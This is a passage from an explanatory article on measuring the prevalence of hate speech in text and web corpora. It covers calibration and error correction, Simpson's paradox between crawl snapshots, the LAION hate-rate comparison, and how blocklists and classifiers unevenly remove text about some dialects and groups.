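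In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) recommend this kind of sampling for rare labels. They divide the texts into bands by score, have people label some texts from each band, and fit a calibration curve that estimates how the chance of a positive label rises with the score. The curve converts each score in the dataset into a probability, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated prevalence. Averaging the raw scores instead can give a badly wrong estimate, because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the text is toxic.

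A sample chosen this way, like a keyword sample, has a far higher share of hate speech than the corpus. Anyone who publishes such a sample should also publish each text's chance of selection, so that others can correct for this.

### A daily measurement at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses scores in a similar way to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views, not the share of posts, so posts with more views count more.

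Each day, the system draws a random sample that favors posts with more views and higher risk scores from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score gives even posts that look harmless some chance of selection. A language model with written instructions then labels the sample, and the system weights each label by the inverse of the post's chance of selection. If two posts have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be selected, that post counts a tenth as much.

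In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was between 6 and 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But relying on them too heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval almost three times as wide as with the ordinary scores, because a few posts with a low chance of selection had very large weights. Making the scores less accurate also widened the interval but introduced hardly any bias.

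Weighting corrects the bias from choosing posts by score, but not mistakes in the language model's labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the posts it labels as violating are harmless. They therefore tune their instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

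Auditors normally report the uncorrected share. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labelling bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. In the invented corpus, the false positive rate is more than four fifths of the measured share. The share clearly needs correcting, but a small error in the estimated false positive rate would change the corrected figure a lot, so an auditor would do better to have people relabel some of the pages.

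Pinterest measures the error rates by sending a random part of the same sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues warn that a set of examples chosen for convenience can give the wrong rates if some kinds of content are harder to label than others.

Pinterest keeps its actual shares of harmful content confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The statistical method is standard, though, and an auditor can apply it to a text corpus by weighting every page or token equally instead of by views.

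### Applying a correction to another dataset

Researchers often want to label part of one dataset and use the result to correct a detector's output on others. Wu and Resnick show that this requires an assumption about what stays the same between the datasets, and that different assumptions can lead to very different answers.

The detector may flag the same share of hateful pages in both datasets, and the same share of harmless pages. For example, it might flag 80% of the hateful pages and 2% of the harmless ones in each. Wu and Resnick call the general form of this assumption "stable class-conditional densities", meaning that the scores of hateful texts have the same distribution in both datasets, as do the scores of harmless texts. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on the yes-or-no version, in which each page is either flagged or not.

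The alternative is to assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that pages with the same score are equally likely to be hateful in both datasets. If 17% of flagged pages and 0.1% of unflagged pages are hateful in the first dataset, the same percentages apply to the second.

Suppose the detector flags 3% of a second corpus. If its error rates are the same as on the first corpus, the prevalence is (3% − 2%) / 78%, or 1.3%. If its calibration curve is the same instead, the prevalence is 3% × 16.7% + 97% × 0.1%, or 0.6%. If the detector flags only 1.9%, the first method gives a negative number and the second gives 0.4%. When the flagged share changes, the first method's estimate changes by more than the share does, and the second method's by less. With this detector, the second method always gives a result between 0.1% and 16.7%, whatever the corpus contains.

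Each assumption fails in different circumstances. A change in the kinds of harmless page can alter the false positive rate. If the second corpus has more news reports about hate, for example, the detector may wrongly flag more pages even though the amount of hate speech is the same. A change in the amount of hate speech alters the calibration curve. If hateful pages became twice as common but were otherwise similar, the hateful share of flagged pages would rise from 17% to 29%. An auditor using the old curve would estimate a prevalence of 0.56% when the true figure was 1%.

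Wu and Resnick suggest considering what causes the label. A disease causes symptoms, so the typical symptoms of sick and healthy people stay the same when the number of sick people changes. This favours the assumption of stable error rates. A comment's words cause readers to see it as toxic, which is closer to the assumption of a stable calibration curve. But the curve can change even if readers always judge the same words in the same way, because two kinds of comment may receive the same score when only one is usually toxic, and their proportions may differ between datasets.

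Wu and Resnick simulated datasets in which they knew the true share, to find out how much a wrong assumption matters. They tried a strong classifier, which separated the two classes well, and a weak one.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable class-conditional densities | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
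| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier led to a good estimate when the right assumption was used. Under the wrong one, its estimates were off by 36 to 65 points, while the strong classifier's were off by 3 to 7. A better classifier therefore gives some protection when an auditor isn't sure which assumption holds.

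Wu and Resnick also estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on three platforms in 2022. Five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. The researchers used the majority labels to calibrate Perspective's scores and applied this calibration to every week of 2022. For each news story, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that one platform wouldn't look worse just because its users preferred controversial stories.

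They put the toxic share at 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. But towards the end of the year, Twitter had a higher share than Reddit assuming a stable calibration curve, and a lower one assuming stable class-conditional densities. The confidence intervals were fairly narrow because they covered only sampling error, which was much smaller than the difference between the two methods.

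A change to Perspective in May 2022 provided some evidence about which method to trust. The new version gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick recalibrated it on the comments from 2021, but the estimates that assumed stable class-conditional densities still fell sharply that month, while those that assumed a stable calibration curve barely moved. Toxicity probably didn't drop suddenly on all three platforms at once, so assuming a stable calibration curve seems the better choice for these comments, though it may not be for hate speech on web pages.

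Auditors can run a similar check by repeating the analysis with a second, independent detector. If one method gives similar results with both detectors and the other doesn't, the first method's assumption is more believable. A more direct check is to label a small sample from the second dataset as well and see what has stayed the same.

### Testing published error rates on a real audit

Mendu and colleagues didn't use their detector's precision (0.73) and recall (0.61) for toxic hate and violence to correct their figure of 0.2% for Common Crawl, but their paper contains enough information to attempt the correction.

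The test set had 491 pages, of which 43 contained toxic hate or violence. A recall of 0.61 means GPT-4o found about 26 of these. With a precision of 0.73, it must have flagged about 36 pages, so about 10 of its flags were wrong. The other 448 pages had no toxic hate or violence, which makes the false positive rate about 10 out of 448, or 2.2%.

GPT-4o's false positive rate on Mendu and colleagues' Common Crawl pages must have been below 2.2%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 2.2% of the pages even if none were hateful, but it flagged only 0.2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then put the share of hateful pages at (0.2% − 2.2%) / (61% − 2.2%), or −3.4%, which is impossible.

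The cause is almost certainly the way they chose the test pages. They first used a broad prompt to narrow a million pages to about 50,000 that might involve harm, then selected pages from each harmful topic and added some unrelated ones. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it leaves out most of the shopping pages, recipes and company websites that a detector would hardly ever mistake for hate speech, so the false positive rate measured on it is far too high for the web as a whole.

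Multiplying the share by precision and dividing by recall gives 0.2% × 0.73 / 0.61, or 0.24%. This figure is no better founded, although it looks much more reasonable. It assumes that 73% of the flagged pages in Common Crawl were truly toxic, as in the test set, where nearly 9% of pages contained toxic hate or violence. If hate is much rarer in Common Crawl, there may be more false alarms for every correct flag. But ordinary pages cause fewer false alarms, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

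If the recall of 61% is roughly right for ordinary pages, the 0.33% calculated earlier is an upper limit, and the true share could be close to zero. The published error rates are useful for comparing detectors on the same test set, but not for correcting the published share.

A little extra labelling would help a great deal. In a million pages, a share of 0.2% is about 2,000 flagged pages. Annotators could check a random 500 of these to estimate GPT-4o's precision on Common Crawl to within about 4 points. Estimating how many toxic pages GPT-4o missed would be harder, because annotators would need to read thousands of unflagged pages to find even a few.

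### When a correction exaggerates a difference

A correction that works for a whole corpus can fail when an auditor compares its parts. Suppose half of the pages in the invented corpus come from forums and half from other websites, and 0.5% of each half is hateful. The detector wrongly flags 3% of the harmless forum pages and 1% of the other harmless pages, so its average false positive rate is still 2%.

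| | Forums | Other websites | Whole corpus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True prevalence | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Labelled proportion | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 1.8% | −0.8% | 0.5% |

The correction gives the overall share exactly, because the errors on forums and other websites average out. But it widens the false difference between the two groups' shares from 2 percentage points to 2.6. The correction divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which enlarges every difference in the labelled proportions, including those that come only from the detector's mistakes.

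In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found this problem in real data. Many studies of online conversations have relied on Perspective, which is due to shut down at the end of 2026, and researchers are likely to replace it with language models. Yue and Vance compared several models with the majority labels of crowdworkers on 1.25 million news comments, each from a conversation with at least one reply.

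The models often wrongly flagged comments as toxic because they addressed someone directly. Among comments that the crowdworkers considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively, of the comments that most of the others considered harmless. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in comments, Haiku flagged fewer of them. For example, it flagged "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy" only in its original form.

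This matters for conversations because people address one another more often in long exchanges. Among the harmless comments, 23% of those that started a conversation contained such a word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies deep. With each level of reply, the toxic share fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowdworkers' labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance applied the standard correction for Haiku's overall error rates, the rise grew to 2.02 points per level.

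They repeated this test in simulations for 471 combinations of dataset, model or classifier, and pattern of conversation, each time estimating the error rates from 2,000 human labels. Where the correction was possible, it moved the result further from the human result in 56% of cases. The corrected 95% confidence intervals were usually wrong too, and in half of the combinations they contained the human result in almost none of the simulations.

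These results concern trends and comparisons, so they don't show that the correction fails for a single overall share. In a smaller sample of the same comments, Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the harmless ones, or 22.3% overall. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this share to 7.6%, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 7.5%. The two figures have to be close because the error rates are averages over the same comments that are being counted.

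An auditor who wants to compare parts of a corpus could measure error rates separately in each part, but each part would then need enough human labels of its own. Yue and Vance propose a method called Threadsafe that needs fewer labels. It chooses comments for human labelling according to how much each one affects the comparison and how hard its label is to predict. It then corrects the model's predictions for all the comments, weighting each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection. For trends such as the one with reply depth, the estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the model makes. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise seen in Haiku's predictions.

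## Comparing corpora, snapshots and filtered versions

Auditors often want to compare the share of hateful text in two collections, such as this year's and last year's web snapshots, or a corpus before and after filtering. Even when both shares are accurate, the comparison can mislead because the collections may contain different proportions of news, forums, shops and other sources.

### Less hate in every source, more in total

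Suppose two snapshots of the web contain only news sites and forums.

| | Snapshot one: share of pages | Snapshot one: hateful | Snapshot two: share of pages | Snapshot two: hateful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 90% | 0.2% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Forums | 10% | 3.0% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Whole snapshot | 100% | 0.48% | 100% | 0.82% |

The share of hate speech halved on news sites and fell by a sixth on forums. But the share in the whole snapshot rose from 0.48% to 0.82%, because forums, where hate speech is much more common, grew from a tenth of the pages to three tenths. An auditor who saw only the totals would probably miss this and report that people were writing more hate speech.

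Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), Simpson didn't consider it a paradox, and it involves no contradiction. The reversal can occur because each total is a weighted average and the two snapshots have different weights.

Reversals like this also happen in real data. In *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020), von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf compared early figures from China and Italy. The share of people with confirmed cases who had died was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, but higher in Italy overall. Most of the Chinese patients were between 30 and 59, while most of the Italian patients were 60 or over and so at greater risk.

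### Reweighting to a common mix

An auditor can check whether the sources themselves have changed by calculating both totals with the same mix of sources. If snapshot two had kept the 90/10 mix of snapshot one, its hateful share would have been 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.5%, or 0.34%, lower than the 0.48% in snapshot one.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues separate three questions about the death rates, and the same questions apply to the snapshots:

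| Question | Calculation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| How much did the total change? | 0.82% − 0.48% | +0.34 |
| How much would it have changed if the mix had stayed the same? | 0.34% − 0.48% | −0.14 |
| How much would it have changed if only the mix had changed? | 1.04% − 0.48% | +0.56 |

The last two changes add up to 0.42 points rather than 0.34. The 0.08-point difference comes from the two changes happening together, mainly because the additional forum pages arrived when forums had become less hateful.

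The size of the improvement depends on the mix the auditor chooses. With the 70/30 mix of snapshot two, the share falls by 0.22 points, from 1.04% to 0.82%, instead of by 0.14 points. Any common mix would show a fall here, because both sources improved. But if the hateful share of forums had risen from 3.0% to 3.5%, the total would fall by 0.04 points with the first mix and rise by 0.08 points with the second. An auditor should therefore also publish the share for each source, so that readers can apply their own mix.

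Reweighting also removes some of the detector's errors from the comparison. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 3% of harmless forum pages and 1% of other harmless pages. Moving a fifth of the corpus from news to forums would therefore raise the labelled proportion by 0.4 percentage points, even if the corpus contained no hate speech. When both figures are weighted to the same mix of sources, these false alarms cancel out, as long as the detector's error rates for each source stay the same.

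The method needs enough labelled pages from every source. If annotators labelled 2,000 random pages from each snapshot, the reweighted fall of 0.14 points would have a standard error of about 0.18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. They would need to label about 14,000 pages per snapshot to reduce the standard error to 0.07 points. The categories also have to be narrow enough, because a change in the total for "forums" might itself come from a change in the balance between gardening and political forums.

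### When the raw total is the right figure

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) distinguishes the surprise of the reversal from the harder problem of deciding whether to act on the total or on the separate cases, each of which sometimes makes sense.

For a developer who plans to train a model on snapshot two as it stands, the raw total of 0.82% is the right figure, because the model will learn from the harmful pages regardless of why there are that many. The total also indicates how many pages a filter would have to remove. If each snapshot had 10 million pages, a perfect filter would delete 48,000 from the first and 82,000 from the second.

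A researcher studying whether websites have become better at moderating hate speech needs the separate shares or the reweighted total. A developer who always takes 80% of the training data from news and 20% from forums should weight the shares by those proportions, which gives 0.76% for snapshot one and 0.58% for snapshot two.

Association statistics also depend on a corpus's mix of sources. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab" in C4, which comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the New York Times, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A corpus with more Al Jazeera articles would therefore tend to have a smaller gap.

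### How the mix of a web crawl can change

The mix of content in a real crawl can change because some website owners turn crawlers away. Many sites have a robots.txt file that lists the crawlers their owners don't want. Crawlers can ignore this file, but those whose operators say they respect it generally do.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

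Their list of AI crawlers includes CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. Between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites barred it, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. If 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites disappeared from a crawl that had included them all, the misinformation sites' share of the total would rise from 17% to 27% without any of them publishing anything new.

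This calculation counts sites, not pages, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied the instructions sites give crawlers, not the contents of Common Crawl. False news is not the same as hate speech. But their results are a good reason to check whether the mix of sources has changed before attributing a rise in harmful content to a change in what people write.

### The Hate Content Rate of two caption datasets

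The best-known claim that larger datasets are more hateful comes from Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*. They studied two datasets from the organisation LAION, which developers have used to train image generators. Each entry pairs an image with its alt text, the short description a website attaches to it. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of a larger collection, has 2.32 billion. Both come from Common Crawl.

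The researchers took 100,000 captions from each dataset file, for a total of 3.2 million from the 32 files of LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the 128 files of LAION-2B-en. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open-source tool with a hate speech classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. The classifier gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for being hateful, targeted (aimed at particular people) and aggressive.

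Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold t:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (number of captions scoring above t) / (number of captions checked).

The figure is the proportion of captions labelled harmful. In the main comparison, a caption counted as harmful if any of its three scores exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Captions checked | Hate Content Rate | 95% confidence interval |
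|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% |

The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold they tried, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5.

Birhane and colleagues describe the increase as nearly 12%, a cautious estimate of the relative change. An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), gives the formula, which compares the bottom of the larger dataset's interval with the top of the smaller one's: (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304, or about 12%. Comparing the two rates themselves gives 15%.

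The absolute change is 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader told only of a 12% or 15% rise might imagine a much larger change. The relative change also depends on whether the auditor counts flagged or unflagged captions. The unflagged share fell from 99.702% to 99.656%, a relative fall of less than 0.05%.

A small difference in rate can still amount to many captions. At these rates, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million flagged captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million. Most of the increase comes from LAION-2B-en having nearly six times as many captions. At LAION-400M's rate, it would contain about 6.9 million flagged captions, so its higher rate accounts for roughly 1.1 million.

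### Whether size explains the higher rate

Each sample contains millions of captions, so the difference between the two datasets is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear that size caused it. A random selection of 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have nearly the same rate as the whole dataset, so adding text raises the rate only if the new text has a higher rate than the text already there.

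The creators had loosened at least one filtering rule. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match, to discard poorly matched pairs, and they lowered the minimum score from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues mention this change as a possible explanation, and add that the larger dataset may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

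The mix of images might also explain the rise. LAION supplies a score for how likely each image is to be "not safe for work", mostly because of sexual content. In the sample from LAION-2B-en, about 6.25% of captions were hateful when the image scored 0.5 or more, and about 0.24% when it scored less. At these rates, increasing the proportion of higher-scoring images from about 1% to 1.7% would raise the overall rate from 0.298% to 0.344%. The labels for LAION-400M came in a different form, so the researchers didn't make the same split there, and their results don't show whether the proportion increased.

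The detector's errors could have a similar effect. It scored a political headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants" as very likely hateful, though some annotators might not call that hate speech. If the false positive rate were 0.05 points higher on the captions in LAION-2B-en, perhaps because it contained more headlines or pornography, that would account for the whole difference. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how the tool's performance varies by topic or variety of English, and they encourage others to repeat the audit with different detectors.

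They also compared the average for each file and found a highly significant difference between the 32 files from one dataset and the 128 from the other. This confirms that the two datasets differ, but it adds little evidence about the effect of size. The files are random parts of the same two datasets, so there are still only two cases to compare, and they differ in filtering rules as well as size.

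A better test would be to build datasets of several sizes with the same rules and check whether the rate rises with size. A simpler test could use the existing data, because the earlier version of the study lists a similarity score among the fields supplied for each pair. An auditor could remove the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score below 0.30 and recalculate the rate. If the difference disappeared, the looser rule would be the likely cause.

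A confidence interval for one dataset doesn't cover its successor, even when both come from the same archive. Birhane and colleagues show that applying the upper end of LAION-400M's interval to the larger dataset would give at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the actual estimate was at least 7.9 million.

### Distance from a reference population

Some comparisons are between a dataset and a population, to see whether groups appear in the dataset as often as they should. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a group's share of the dataset and q is its share of the reference population, the divergence is the sum, over all groups, of

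p × ln(p / q).

It is zero when the dataset matches the reference exactly, and grows as they move apart. Suppose 70% of the gendered words in a corpus refer to men and 30% to women, and the reference is an even split:

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.082.

A corpus with 30% male words and 70% female words also scores 0.082. The divergence measures how far a dataset is from the reference but not in which direction, so anyone who reports it should give the groups' shares as well. (Some software uses logarithms to base 2, which would turn the same gap into 0.119.)

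The divergence can also be very small when a minority is missing altogether. If a group makes up 1% of the reference population and never appears in the dataset, while all other groups keep their relative sizes, the score is only 0.010, much lower than for the 70/30 split. Swapping the dataset and reference in the formula would make the score infinite. Neither result does much to help an auditor judge how badly the dataset serves that group.

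### Who chooses the reference

Zhang and colleagues define the reference as a "known or assumed" population, so the choice is largely up to the person doing the measuring. If the reference in the example were 60% male instead of 50%, the score for the 70/30 corpus would fall from 0.082 to 0.022, and the score for the 30/70 corpus would rise to 0.184.

WinoBias is a set of test sentences about 40 occupations, which researchers use to check whether a program relies on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each occupation appears equally often, whereas in US employment statistics some of these jobs are far more common than others. Compared with those statistics, WinoBias scores 0.1603 on the measure, about twice as high as the 70/30 corpus.

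Zhang and colleagues call this a significant representativeness bias, but they explain that the designers balanced the occupations on purpose so that common jobs wouldn't dominate the test. The score would be zero if the reference gave all 40 jobs equal shares, and that seems the better reference for a test of stereotypes. The employment statistics would make more sense for judging how well a dataset reflects the workforce.

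A suitable baseline is harder to choose for a pretraining corpus. Deas and colleagues compare the share of African American Language in 12 corpora with the population of the United States. The software they used classified 0.07% of C4's documents as African American Language, and between 0.0009% and 0.18% of the documents in the other corpora. These shares are far below the African American share of the population. But not all African Americans use the variety, and those who do may not use it in everything they write online, so population figures don't show what share of web pages to expect. The shares are so low that the variety is very probably underrepresented by any sensible standard, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

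Using the US population as the reference also leaves out most of the world's English speakers, so a corpus could match it perfectly and still represent English speakers as a whole badly. Dodge and colleagues estimated where the pages in C4 were hosted and found 51.3% in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures probably understate how much people in those countries wrote.

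Auditors should base the reference on the dataset's purpose, and the people the dataset is meant to serve should have a say in the choice. Auditors who can't settle on one reference can report the result for two or three.

### C4 before and after its blocklist

A filter changes both the amount of harmful text in a corpus and the mix of everything else. Dodge and colleagues showed this in 2021 by recreating C4 without one of its filters, a blocklist that removed every document containing a listed "bad" word. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

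They used software to estimate the variety of English in each document, and calculated how much of each variety the blocklist had removed.

| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---:|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Deas and colleagues later repeated the comparison. They counted 447,032 documents in African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, which implies that the list removed 37%, close to the original figure. The software often misidentifies the dialect, so some of the removed documents were probably not in African American Language.

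The list removed much text that it was not meant to remove. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into groups by topic, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among mentions of identity, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small manual check, 22% of documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these were about same-sex marriage.

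Such a filter would look successful if judged only by the share of harmful text. Suppose a blocklist removes 700,000 pages from the invented corpus of 10 million, including 15,000 of the 50,000 hateful ones. The hateful share falls by about a quarter, from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the corpus had 10,000 pages in a minority dialect and the list removed 42% of them, the dialect's share would fall by more than a third, from 0.1% to 0.06%.

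### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier extended this kind of comparison to seven filters, including C4's blocklist. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl and searched them for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions, and they grouped the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" origin group covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

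The filters were two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two "quality" filters, which keep documents that resemble a chosen collection of good writing. The figures are the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
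| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity Check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, while Perspective removed almost equal shares of all four groups. The results don't quite support Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that the word lists and classifiers always affect women most. The Hatebase list removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. For Perspective, the gap of 0.02 points between Western women and the other groups amounts to about four mentions per sample, which could easily be due to chance.

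The C4 result also looks smaller in absolute terms. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and removing the shares in the table gives 21.2%. The filter therefore only slightly widened an existing gap between men and women. Pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, so part of the difference comes from removing sexual content, which a developer may well want to do.

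The two classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity Check 2,155, but they had only about 950 in common, which is 35.8% of those FastText flagged and about a quarter of those flagged by at least one classifier. If one corpus were cleaned with FastText and another with Profanity Check, the reductions in harmful text could be similar while the harmful sentences left in each were quite different.

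The experiment covers only people well known enough to be in the database, where men and Westerners are heavily overrepresented. It can't show what happens to sentences that mention "immigrants" or "lesbians" without naming anyone.

The quality filters removed far more text than the other filters, but they were less likely to remove sentences that the word lists or classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, while the OpenWebText version kept 55% and 69.3%. Both filters therefore reduced the number of flagged sentences but raised their share of the remaining text. If 0.5% of the sentences had been flagged at the start, the share would be 0.53% after the first filter and 0.63% after the second. Mendu and colleagues' comparison of three corpora suggested a similar effect for pages that discuss harm.

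## Why datasets with equal shares can produce classifiers with unequal errors

A classifier can learn very different associations with a group from two labelled datasets that contain the same share of hate speech. Suppose each dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are hateful and 2,000 mention group A. In one, the even dataset, hate speech is as common among comments that mention the group as among those that don't. In the other, the skewed dataset, most of the hateful comments mention the group.

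| | Even dataset | Skewed dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful, of the 2,000 comments that mention group A | 200 (10%) | 800 (40%) |
| Hateful, of the 8,000 other comments | 800 (10%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Hateful, of all 10,000 comments | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

If a new comment's wording doubles the odds of hate (the number of hateful comments for each harmless one), the odds in the even dataset rise from 1:9 to 2:9. That is a probability of 2/11, or 18%, whoever the comment mentions. In the skewed dataset, the odds for a comment that mentions group A rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. For any other comment, they rise from 1:39 to 2:39, a probability of 5%.

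After training on the skewed dataset, a classifier that flags comments with a probability of being harmful above 50% would therefore flag some comments that mention group A but let through comments with otherwise the same wording that don't. The rest of the wording would have to multiply the odds by more than 1.5 for the classifier to flag a comment that mentions the group, and by more than 39 for one that doesn't.

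Suppose the wording appears in 20% of hateful comments and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not they mention group A. With no other clues, the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless comments that mention the group and none of the other harmless comments. It would also miss every hateful comment that didn't mention the group. The classifier would have learned the probabilities in its training data correctly, but if those probabilities came from how someone searched for hateful comments, they would be wrong for comments on an ordinary website.

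The overall share therefore doesn't determine how strongly hateful content is associated with mentions of a group. An overall share of 10% is compatible with any hateful share from 0% to 50% among the comments that mention group A, given a suitable share among the other comments.

### The word "gay" in Wikipedia comments

A real dataset had a skew much like that of the invented one. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers compared how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test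 set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | about 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages containing the most affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share into line with that of the whole dataset, separately for short and long comments. For comparison, they trained another set of models with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles.

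The comparison closely resembles the example of the even and skewed datasets. Both additions consisted of the same number of harmless texts, so the enlarged datasets had nearly the same toxic share. They differed only in the association between the terms and toxicity.

The researchers tested the models on 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. For each term, they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up these differences. Training with the targeted passages reduced the sum by 29% compared with the original training data, while training with the random passages increased it by 5%. Differences in the rate of missed toxic sentences also shrank, by 16%. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

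This is good evidence that the skew caused much of the problem and that balancing can help. But balancing did not remove the differences, and the test used artificial sentences and a simple neural network that is now out of date. Two years later, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) still described toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

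### Gaps in newer detectors

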